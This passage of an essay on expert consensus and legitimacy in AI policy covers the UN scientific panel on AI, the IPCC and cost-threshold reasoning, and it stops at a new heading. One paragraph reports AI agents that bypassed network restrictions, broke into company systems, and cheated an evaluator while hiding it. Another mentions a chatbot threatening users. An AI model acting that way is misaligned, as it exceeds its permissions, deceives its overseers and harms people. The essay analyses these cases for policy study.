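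The report also makes claims that go beyond research priorities, including that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt the best safety practices. Its organisers sent a draft to the steering committee and conference participants and revised it in response to several rounds of comments. This is a sensible way to write a shared agenda, but it does not measure how many contributors accept each sentence. A journalist would need evidence that the experts had endorsed the claim about a biological attack before attributing it to "100 experts from 13 countries".

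The report also lists "agreed risk thresholds" among the priorities that recur in every policy area. A threshold would specify how much danger should stop a developer from releasing a model. Two contributors could both support this priority even if one wants to stop any release with a one in a million chance of disaster and the other wants to allow any release with a chance below one in a hundred.

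## Whether expert agreement confers authority to decide

Suppose a panel of AI specialists agreed on every part of a proposal for compulsory audits, from the tests to the budget. Its members might argue that they should settle the matter themselves instead of advising a legislature:

1. Some AI policies are better than others.
2. Experts know better than other people which ones those are.
3. People who know better should have the authority to decide.
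4. So experts should decide.

The philosopher David Estlund examines this argument in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He is willing to grant the first two premises, although the second is doubtful when a choice depends on how much delay or danger is worth accepting. He rejects the third, answering someone who claims power because they know more with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

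Authority to decide is the power to impose a duty to obey on others. A friend who is a brilliant accountant may know exactly how you should invest your savings, and you might be foolish to ignore the advice, but the friend still has no right to move your money without your permission.

Choosing the experts more carefully would not repair the argument. Estlund thinks power over others needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people could reasonably doubt any list of qualified rulers because those on it may share an unidentified bias. Most of the panellists in Saeri and colleagues' study, for example, were in North America or Europe. A Kenyan could respect their qualifications and still object to their making rules for Kenya.

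Estlund thinks knowledge is relevant to political authority. In his view, people have a duty to obey democratic laws partly because democratic procedures tend to produce better decisions than chance would. But he also thinks the procedure must be one that nobody can reasonably reject, and that rule by experts fails this test.

### Replies to Estlund

Defenders of expert rule can argue that citizens already live under it, since the US Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the market without asking voters. Estlund can accept this example because the agency got its power from Congress, which can take it away, and not from its scientists' knowledge of pharmacology. The example does show that voters need not approve each decision.

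Another reply is that good results can justify authority. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better meet the standards that already apply to them by following the first's directions than by relying on their own judgment. This fits air traffic control well because pilots want to avoid collisions, controllers can see what pilots cannot, and anyone can check the accident record. It fits AI policy less well because people want different things from AI and the experts' record on long-run risk is almost impossible to check.

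The benefit of giving experts the final say also depends on how often governments ignore them. Suppose an expert panel would make the right decision about releasing an AI model 80% of the time, and a legislature acting alone would do so 60% of the time. A legislature that followed the panel's advice nine times out of ten would be right 78% of the time, so giving the panel the final say would add only two percentage points. If the legislature followed the advice one time in ten, it would be right 62% of the time, and the gain would be 18 points. The case for expert authority is therefore strongest where politicians rarely follow expert advice, but those politicians are also the least likely to grant that authority.

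A third reply focuses on the people harmed by bad decisions. In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. A jury that convicts someone without looking at the evidence wrongs the defendant, even if it followed the correct procedure. A government that ignored good evidence that a model was dangerous might similarly wrong the people the model later injured, many of whom might live abroad and have had no vote.

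Brennan is right that decision-makers owe something to the people they put at risk. But an expert witness does not replace the jury, even when the jury is careless. The court can tell jurors to consider the testimony, and a judge can set aside a conviction that the evidence does not support. An equivalent for AI would be a law that requires ministers to publish their reasons for rejecting a panel's advice and allows a court to check whether they considered that advice.

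### Citizens choose the ends, experts advise on the means

Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996) and developed it in a 2012 essay, *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*. Under his proposal, citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off, while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Expert opinion also filters the options, so politicians may choose among policies based on theories that some reputable experts accept, but not those based on theories the experts have rejected.

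Citizens then have to trust reasoning they cannot follow. Christiano answers this problem with a chain of people who have overlapping knowledge. A machine learning researcher can explain a test to a technically trained official, who can explain its result to a minister's adviser, who can explain the choice to the public. Nobody in the chain understands everything, but each person can question the next. Rival parties and interest groups have a reason to expose anyone who misleads the others.

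In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke distinguished experts who act as issue advocates, arguing for one option, from those who act as honest brokers, setting out the available options and what each would do so that somebody else can choose. Asked what to do about dangerous models, an advocate might recommend compulsory audits, whereas an honest broker would also describe liability, insurance, licensing and doing nothing.

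Pielke thinks only some situations call for a broker. He contrasts a group sheltering from a possible tornado with a group debating abortion. The first group shares a goal, so information about the tornado's path nearly settles what to do, but more facts will not bring the second group to agreement. People who expect AI to cause human extinction tend to see AI policy as similar to the tornado case, and are puzzled that others want to discuss the options. Their critics think a forecast alone cannot settle AI policy, because the choice involves jobs, liberty and economic power as well as survival.

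Choosing the means sometimes involves choosing between ends. Suppose voters tell an agency to keep the yearly chance of a serious AI accident below one in 1,000 at the lowest cost. The engineers find that the cheapest method is to read everyone's conversations with AI models. The next cheapest costs five times as much but protects privacy. The voters never said how much privacy was worth to them, and might not have known until they saw the two prices. If the engineers choose the cheaper method, they make a political decision that looks technical.

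Christiano's scheme can still work if experts keep bringing such choices back to the public or its representatives, so that people can revise their aims as they learn what they would have to give up to achieve them. But the experts still have to notice that a choice involves values, and they decide which options to offer. The values that enter through inductive risk are even harder to notice, because they affect how experts interpret the evidence.

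### How the UN chose its AI panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the most ambitious attempt so far to apply this division of labour to AI worldwide. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports that synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses. Governments discuss policy at a separate annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

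The resolution, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025, also sets out how to choose the 40 members. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of candidates, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

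More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to the Inquirer, and two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the candidates. The appointment was more contentious than the resolution had been. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States requested a vote in February 2026 and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank.

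The 117 votes are not evidence for anything the panel later wrote about AI, because government approval of the people making a claim does not make the claim more likely to be true. The selection rules may help indirectly, since members from many countries and disciplines are less likely to share teachers and funders, and their errors may therefore be more independent. But a government might nominate someone whose views it likes, which would reduce this benefit.

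Appointment contributes more to legitimacy because it gives the panel a mandate from the General Assembly to report on the science of AI, which no self-appointed group has, however distinguished. The panel cannot bind anyone, and the Assembly could not have given it that power, since the Assembly itself can only make recommendations to states on a subject like AI. The US objection that the UN should not "regulate or stifle" AI therefore poorly describes what the panel can do, although reports can influence governments that do have the power to regulate it.

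Counting governments is also an imperfect way of counting people. Only 61% of the UN's 193 members voted for the list, each with one vote regardless of population, and many of them do not hold free elections. Citizens of a dictatorship that voted yes have not authorised the panel the way voters authorise a parliament.

### Findings, predictions and the line between them

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met. The panel warned that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also said it could not draw confident conclusions on some questions, such as how AI affects employment and how much AI helps people who want to make biological weapons.

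At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should test new models. The co-chair Yoshua Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The Secretary-General, a political official, had already told governments not to wait. Christiano and Pielke recommend roughly this division of roles.

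The report itself does not always keep to the panel's mandate. After describing how AI neglects most of the world's languages and cultures, the panel writes that "proactive investment is needed". It also calls a UN-based forum for discussion between developers, states and scientists "one promising option". Few readers will object to either statement, but both go beyond the evidence to what somebody ought to do. By contrast, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, an article in Tech Policy Press, criticises the panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over AI. Recommending them would have exceeded the panel's mandate.

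In September the panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It concerns AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

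The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It found that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones, but it gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. A government can therefore accept the panel's account of the break-in while doubting the worst predictions. The release is less cautious when it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", which at the UN usually refers to joint action against threats to peace.

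### Critics of the panel

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such a panel needs enough government involvement to reach readers who can act on its work, but not so much that it loses credibility. Governments will use its work if they think it responds to their circumstances, but scientists will trust it only if it can report things governments dislike.

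Oweke doubts that the panel's design secures either. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the panel, while richer countries opposed giving them any. The states could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that left open who would write the panel's rules of procedure. Governments agreed more readily that technology companies should be kept at a distance, yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology firms.

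The panel can answer that members serve in a personal capacity, promise not to take instructions from any government or employer, and must keep their disclosures up to date. These safeguards would work better if outsiders knew how the panel makes decisions. Britain asked the new members to publish how they would handle disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the July report did not explain how the panel decides on a text when its members disagree.

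Other critics object to the report's wording. The panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, notes that this definition leaves out the people who build them. By contrast, a 2019 definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, referred to "human-defined objectives", and the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "is designed to operate" with some autonomy. Salvaggio fears that policies based on the panel's definition will overlook developers' responsibility, and attributes the wording partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk.

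The evidence for that explanation is thin, because the OECD itself dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. A definition of AI also need not specify who is liable for it, just as a law can define a car without mentioning the manufacturer. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel discusses developers elsewhere, stating that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm from persuasive AI. But Salvaggio is right that choosing a definition can have political effects nobody voted for, especially if legislators copy it.

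In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the related complaint that the September brief treats a company's failure to secure its systems as a mystery about the AI model, when liability law would be reason enough to act. The panel's press release partly answers them by calling neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it describes agents adopting goals of their own as the graver concern. Engineers and lawyers could accept every fact about the break-in and still disagree about which part deserves the most attention.

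### Signing a text without believing all of it

The July report has been described as three different kinds of agreement. According to its disclaimer, it is a "broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". At the launch, the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called it "the minimum we all agree on" and also said that the members had built "toward the center".

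Suppose five members privately put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 40%. All five agree that the chance is at least 0.1%, and the median estimate is 5%. Four of the five would accept "at least 1%", which might count as a broad consensus. All five could also sign the sentence "AI may lead to catastrophe", but readers could not tell from it that the estimates differ by a factor of 400.

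Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. Accepting a claim means agreeing to treat it as settled for some purpose, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence during a trial. Margaret Gilbert argued in the 1980s that a group can jointly accept a view that some or even all of its members do not personally hold. Panel members may accept a sentence as the group's position because they had a fair hearing, because the deadline was near, or because they wanted to keep other sentences in the text.

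John Beatty described such a case in *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006). In the 1950s, a panel of geneticists advised the US National Academy of Sciences on how much radiation people could safely receive. The members disagreed considerably about the genetic damage, but they worried that the public would stop listening to geneticists who could not agree. They had to weigh that risk against reporting their disagreement accurately, and they presented a more united position than their private views supported.

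A united text can therefore make a panel look more authoritative while making its agreement weaker evidence. Readers assume that every member judged the claim to be true, but some may only have judged that the panel should present a united position. In a July UN press release, the official who coordinates the panel's secretariat added to the appearance of authority by calling its findings "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", although the report describes consultation with outside experts as a later step.

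Beatty and Alfred Moore proposed a remedy in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010). They argue that a group earns authority from the quality of its deliberation, and that a minority with serious objections improves that deliberation. They propose that members accept a position as the group's once they think the group has properly heard the objections, and that the group publish how many members still disagree and why. The minority would then endorse the process while still disagreeing with the position.

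The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested something similar for the UN panel, with approval by two thirds of members and published notes of dissent. Companies or governments might quote a single dissenter to justify doing nothing. Publishing the number of dissenters reduces that risk, because readers can see whether the person quoted was one of two or one of 20.

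### The International AI Safety Report and the climate panel

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio also chairs, is less closely tied to governments. More than 100 experts contributed to it. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content. Britain, China and other countries backed the report, but *TIME* reported that the United States, which had backed the previous year's report, declined to do so. The science had not become weaker in the meantime, so the change in American support is evidence about American politics rather than the report.

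The UK government, which commissioned the series, said in 2024 that the first edition highlighted areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". The series does this mainly in the text. For example, according to the 2025 edition, some experts think a loss of control over AI is implausible, some think it is likely, and others think it is fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. This is more informative than "AI may lead to catastrophe", but readers cannot learn from it how many experts hold each view.

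Agreement between the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two share a chair and the UN panel cites the *International AI Safety Report* for several of its central points. One of these is the dilemma that evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) involves governments much more closely. All 195 participating governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*). Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also slows the work and brings political negotiation into the wording. In 2014, governments removed charts of emissions by groups of countries from one summary, although the charts stayed in the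 full report.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report 2026 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisory panel | Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau selects them |
| Who approves the text | The panel | The writers | Governments approve the summary line by line |
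| How readers learn of disagreement | A general disclaimer and some passages in the text | Descriptions of rival views | Standard terms for confidence and likelihood |

The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how much it agrees. Where the evidence allows, it also states a likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "virtually certain" at least 99%. With such a scale, the five members in the example above could not all have used the word "may" to avoid stating a likelihood.

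The IPCC's scale would suit AI catastrophes badly, however. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, which is "extremely unlikely" on the scale (up to 5%). The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, which is "exceptionally unlikely" (up to 1%). Most readers would find both phrases reassuring and miss the eightfold difference in risk. A panel would do better to publish numerical probabilities for rare disasters.

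### A ban with two conditions for lifting it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Bengio and his fellow computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, along with politicians, religious leaders and celebrities.

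Scientific consensus would serve as evidence that superintelligence was safe, while public buy-in would make it legitimate to go ahead. Requiring both to lift the ban avoids the mistake Estlund criticises, because scientists who were certain that superintelligence was safe would still need the public's permission. The public could not lift the ban without scientific consensus either.

The Statement does not say who would decide that either condition had been met. For the first, someone would have to choose which scientists to count and what share of them must agree. If the rule required 95% agreement, a group of 6% could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The choice of scientists could also determine the result, because safety researchers fear superintelligence the most and the developers' own staff have the most to gain from it.

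The UN panel's mandate includes documenting scientific agreement and disagreement, but it summarises existing research and has no rule for when agreement is broad enough to certify as a consensus. If its finding automatically ended a worldwide ban, the panel would no longer be an adviser, and governments would fight over every appointment. Bengio hopes to avoid such fights by not making recommendations. The panel could instead publish the distribution of expert opinion and let a political body decide whether there was enough agreement.

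The evidence required for a consensus may also be impossible to get in advance, because nobody can test a superintelligence before building one. Supporters of the Statement could reply that scientists could learn from weaker AI systems first, just as regulators approve new drugs in stages, beginning with small doses. But the UN panel's September brief leaves open whether safeguards that work on today's agents will work on agents that understand those safeguards.

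"Public buy-in" could likewise mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, in one country or worldwide. A superintelligence built in California would affect people in Brazil, who have no vote in American elections. Support could also fall after the ban ended, and the Statement has no procedure for reimposing the ban.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would give part of the idea legal force. According to *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of these provisions is a test of scientific consensus or public support. Elected representatives could still end the ban by repealing the law. Repeal would be a recognised way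 of consenting on Americans' behalf, but Congress could do it while scientists still disagreed about safety.

### How much risk the public will accept

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults alongside the Statement. In it, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns on the issue, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but a 2025 Gallup survey found a similar preference. There, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules.

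These polls show that most Americans want caution, but not how much risk they would accept. The 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it is proven safe and people who would never accept it, and no scientific consensus could win over the second group. Respondents may also have had different standards for "proven safe".

Researchers have tried to measure risk tolerance more precisely for other technologies. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared accident statistics with benefits and concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them. If that applies to AI, people may tolerate very little risk from a superintelligence, which hardly anyone would have chosen to live with.

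In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned Starr's assumption that people find a risk acceptable if they put up with it. They asked people directly, and their respondents thought many familiar activities and technologies should be much safer than they were. Living with a danger is therefore weak evidence of consent to it, and the fact that more than a billion people use AI is weak evidence that they consent to its risks.

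A more useful survey would ask people for the highest chance of human extinction by 2100 they would accept in return for specified benefits from AI. The table gives invented results for such a survey.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Respondents who would accept it |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 80% |
| 0.1% | 55% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median in the tournament) | 35% |
| 3% (experts' median in the tournament) | 15% |

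Given these answers, a government following the majority would not need to know whether the experts or the superforecasters were right, because most people would reject both levels of risk. If the majority's limit were 1%, the government's decision would depend on which estimate it accepted. Citizens would set the limit and forecasters would estimate the risk, as Christiano's division of labour requires.

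Real answers would be less tidy, because people find it hard to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in a million. Researchers would have to ask in several ways and check that the answers matched. Setting the limit by majority would also not settle what the majority owes the 20% who would not accept even a one in a million chance, since they would face the same risk as everyone else.

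## When agreement should change a policymaker's decision

A policymaker can often work out how accurate an expert estimate needs to be before consulting any experts. Suppose a safeguard for AI systems costs $2 billion and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss. If the chance of the loss without the safeguard is p, the safeguard is worth its cost when

0.5 × p × $100 billion > $2 billion,

that is, when p is above 4%.

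Suppose a panel puts the chance at 15%. The policymaker may suspect the panel of exaggerating, since people who fear AI are more likely to study it. But the policymaker only needs to know whether the panel has inflated the chance by a factor of more than 3.75 (15% divided by 4%).

| Panel's exaggeration | Actual chance | Average loss prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | $7.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
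| Threefold | 5% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Fivefold | 3% | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

A fivefold error is plausible. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The estimate of how well the safeguard works matters just as much. If the safeguard cut the chance of the loss by a quarter instead of half, it would be worth its cost only if that chance were above 8%, and a panel that had only doubled the estimated risk would mislead the policymaker. The calculation also assumes that a certain cost of $2 billion is as bad as a 2% chance of losing $100 billion. People who buy insurance prefer the certain cost, and a government that shares their caution would adopt the safeguard at a risk below 4%.

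The same method can be used to estimate how much further research is worth. Suppose the policymaker considers 15% and 3% equally likely to be right. Buying the safeguard immediately has an average net benefit of $2.5 billion. Learning the true figure first, and buying only if it is 15%, raises the average to $2.75 billion. Further research is therefore worth at most $250 million, and less if the loss could happen while the policymaker waits.

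### Acting on a divided panel

Suppose five experts put the chance of the loss at 5%, 8%, 15%, 30% and 60%. They have no consensus, but every estimate is above 4%, so the policymaker can buy the safeguard without deciding who is right.

Agreement may also fail to help. Even if all five experts said 15%, their agreement would not show how much the safeguard reduces the chance. If it cut the chance by only a tenth, it would prevent an average loss of $1.5 billion and cost $2 billion. Agreement that the chance is "at least 1%" would not help either, because the chance could still be above or below 4%.

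Disagreement matters most when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. If eight experts say 3% and two say 63%, the average is again 15%. A policymaker who trusts all ten equally should still buy the safeguard, but the decision then depends on two people. A policymaker who sees the separate estimates can ask those two for their reasons. They may know of a weakness in banking software that the others have not examined, and an engineer could check whether it exists.

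Separate estimates of the chance, the size of the loss and the effect of the safeguard also stay useful for longer than a verdict that the safeguard is worthwhile. If the price rises to $5 billion, the policymaker can use the estimates to calculate that the threshold is now 10%, without asking the panel to meet again.

### Regulation that is hard to undo

A government that buys the safeguard needlessly wastes at most $2 billion. When regulation is expensive and hard to reverse, the possible losses from regulating and from not regulating are closer in size. Suppose a government is considering a ban on publishing the weights of the most capable AI models, which are the numbers anyone would need to run a copy. Allowing publication is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. But a ban may be hard to reverse too, because companies and researchers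 who leave the country may not come back.

Suppose banning publication costs $10 billion in lost products and research, and halves the chance of the $100 billion loss. The ban is then worth its cost only if the chance without it is above 20%, so a panel's estimate of 15% is a reason against it. The policymaker now has to worry about underestimates as well as exaggeration. A ban would result in a net loss of $8.5 billion if the true chance is 3%, but a net gain of $10 billion if it is 40%.

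A temporary ban might be better than either choice. If the policymaker considers 3% and 40% equally likely, a permanent ban has an average net benefit of $0.75 billion. Suppose a one-year ban costs an extra $1 billion, and tests during that year would reveal the right figure. The government would then make the ban permanent only if the chance was 40%, and the average net benefit would be $4 billion. But if the tests did not settle the question, the government would have spent $1 billion and would still face the same choice.

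### Whether to use the probabilities at all

Some critics would reject the first step of these calculations when the loss is human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing that has happened resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Another is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the size rises. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics.

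The third is to point to a good forecasting record, but such a record is almost no evidence of how well someone judges rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, overstating it ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

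They also object on grounds of legitimacy. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the danger.

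No panel has a good answer to the argument about forecasting records, but Narayanan and Kapoor make it about estimates of extinction risk. It has less force against estimates of a $100 billion loss, which experts can at least compare with past cyberattacks and financial crises. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who uses the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. Scores published since then weaken that advice, because superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

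A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that governments should also check that their policies would be adequate if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it is a value judgment about who should bear the consequences of not knowing the risk. Someone exposed to a danger they never chose could just as reasonably place the burden of proof on the developers.

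Their requirement that policies help even when the risk is negligible is stricter than it sounds. A security rule that costs $2 billion and prevents $3 billion of ordinary fraud would meet it, but a fire brigade would not, since it is worth paying for only because fires happen. A government that declines the $2 billion safeguard because of its cost is acting as though the chance of the loss were below 4%, even if it ignores the numbers.

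Another reader pointed out that a single probability from any panel may already assume that people will respond to the danger. A policymaker needs to know what would happen with and without a policy. The chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity may be close to zero because people would deflect it, but that is no reason to stop preparing to deflect one. In the safeguard example, the panel's 15% is useful only if the panellists assumed there would be no safeguard.

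### Building a consensus first

Bommasani is more hopeful about what experts can contribute. He thinks policymakers should give special weight to scientific consensus and rigorous evidence. To help build that consensus, he suggests that the NeurIPS conference start by setting up a standing working group, adding a track for papers that try to establish agreement, and holding debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

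He suggests starting with two technical questions: which tests of AI models deserve trust, and which models a law should cover. Former President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, selected models by the amount of computation used to train them, and researchers disagree about whether that is a good guide to risk.

Bommasani accepts that AI researchers disagree immensely. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. He argues that consensus is still worth pursuing, because climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached it only through sustained effort. People who disagree about fundamentals can still agree on something narrower, such as the need for better measurements or how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, experts broadly agree that an openly published model should be judged by its "marginal"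 risk, the danger it adds to what already exists, even though they disagree about how large that risk is.

This is a good answer for technical questions. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test their models with methods that reflect the "state of the art", so a consensus on those methods would directly affect what regulators demand. It helps less with the $2 billion safeguard, because experts who agree to measure marginal risk may still disagree about whether that risk is above or below 4%.

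Consensus can also take a long time. The IPCC, which Bommasani takes as his model, has produced six full assessments in 37 years. He also acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead scientists to play down extreme possibilities, because they can agree more easily on expected outcomes. AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a panel that wrote only what everyone could accept might describe routine losses well but omit a $100 billion loss.

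### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a government waiting for strong evidence may never get it. AI companies hold much of the evidence and often have reasons to keep it private. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

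Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules generate the missing evidence.

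Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess each model's risks. By their count, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required outside assessments in February 2025, though China, the European Union and South Korea partly required them.

This fits the example of the temporary ban, where the benefit came entirely from what the government learned during the year. If developers could keep their incidents and test results secret, the government might learn very little.

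Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their proposals would burden developers by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This is less reassuring for a small company that has made no such promises. Others fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This is convincing, but the line between process rules and stricter ones is less clear than they suggest. For example, a process rule that requires an outsider to spend six weeks assessing a model before its release works like a six-week ban on releasing it.

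They criticise the other two camps. They quote Narayanan and Kapoor among those who would delay acting on speculative risks. They also criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors for advocating evidence-based AI policy without disclosing that five of its authors had ties to for-profit companies.

The three positions differ less in practice than their tone suggests. The 2024 article argued for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept something similar for substantive rules. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking that responds to new evidence, which requires collecting it. A duty to report incidents costs little and is easy to repeal, so a government could adopt it without first deciding which position is right.

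### Manufactured doubt

Demands for more evidence can also be a tactic for delaying regulation. Casper and colleagues describe how, in past disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies facing regulation promoted biased science and told the public that the evidence was too weak to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

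Requiring unanimity makes this tactic easy. Suppose the evidence for a claim is so good that each expert, judging independently, has a 95% chance of accepting it. A panel of 20 would be unanimous only 36% of the time, and a panel of 100 less than 1% of the time. A company that wanted delay could publicise one of the five or so sincere dissenters that a panel of 100 would normally contain, without having to bribe or persuade anyone. If the rule required 80% agreement instead, the company would have to win over about 16 more experts.

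Dissent is harder to exploit when a panel publishes the number of dissenters, their reasons and any financial interests. According to Bommasani, the IPCC's reports come with comments that record objections from authors and reviewers. Readers can then see whether an objection affects the decision. For example, a dissenter might put the chance of the $100 billion loss at 6% when the rest of the panel says 15%. That dissenter disagrees about the risk but has no reason to oppose the safeguard.

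Policymakers can also make the opposite mistake and treat sincere doubt as a tactic. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess which of several quotations came from opponents of AI regulation and which from people who opposed action on tobacco or climate change. The quotations do sound alike, but whether such an argument is sound depends on the evidence available at the time. When a doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence about most risks from advanced AI.

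A better test is whether the doubters want the evidence they say is missing. A company that calls the risks of AI unproven may well be sincere if it supports rules that would reveal them, but it gives people reason to distrust it if it opposes reporting incidents.

### Cryptographers assess an AI discovery

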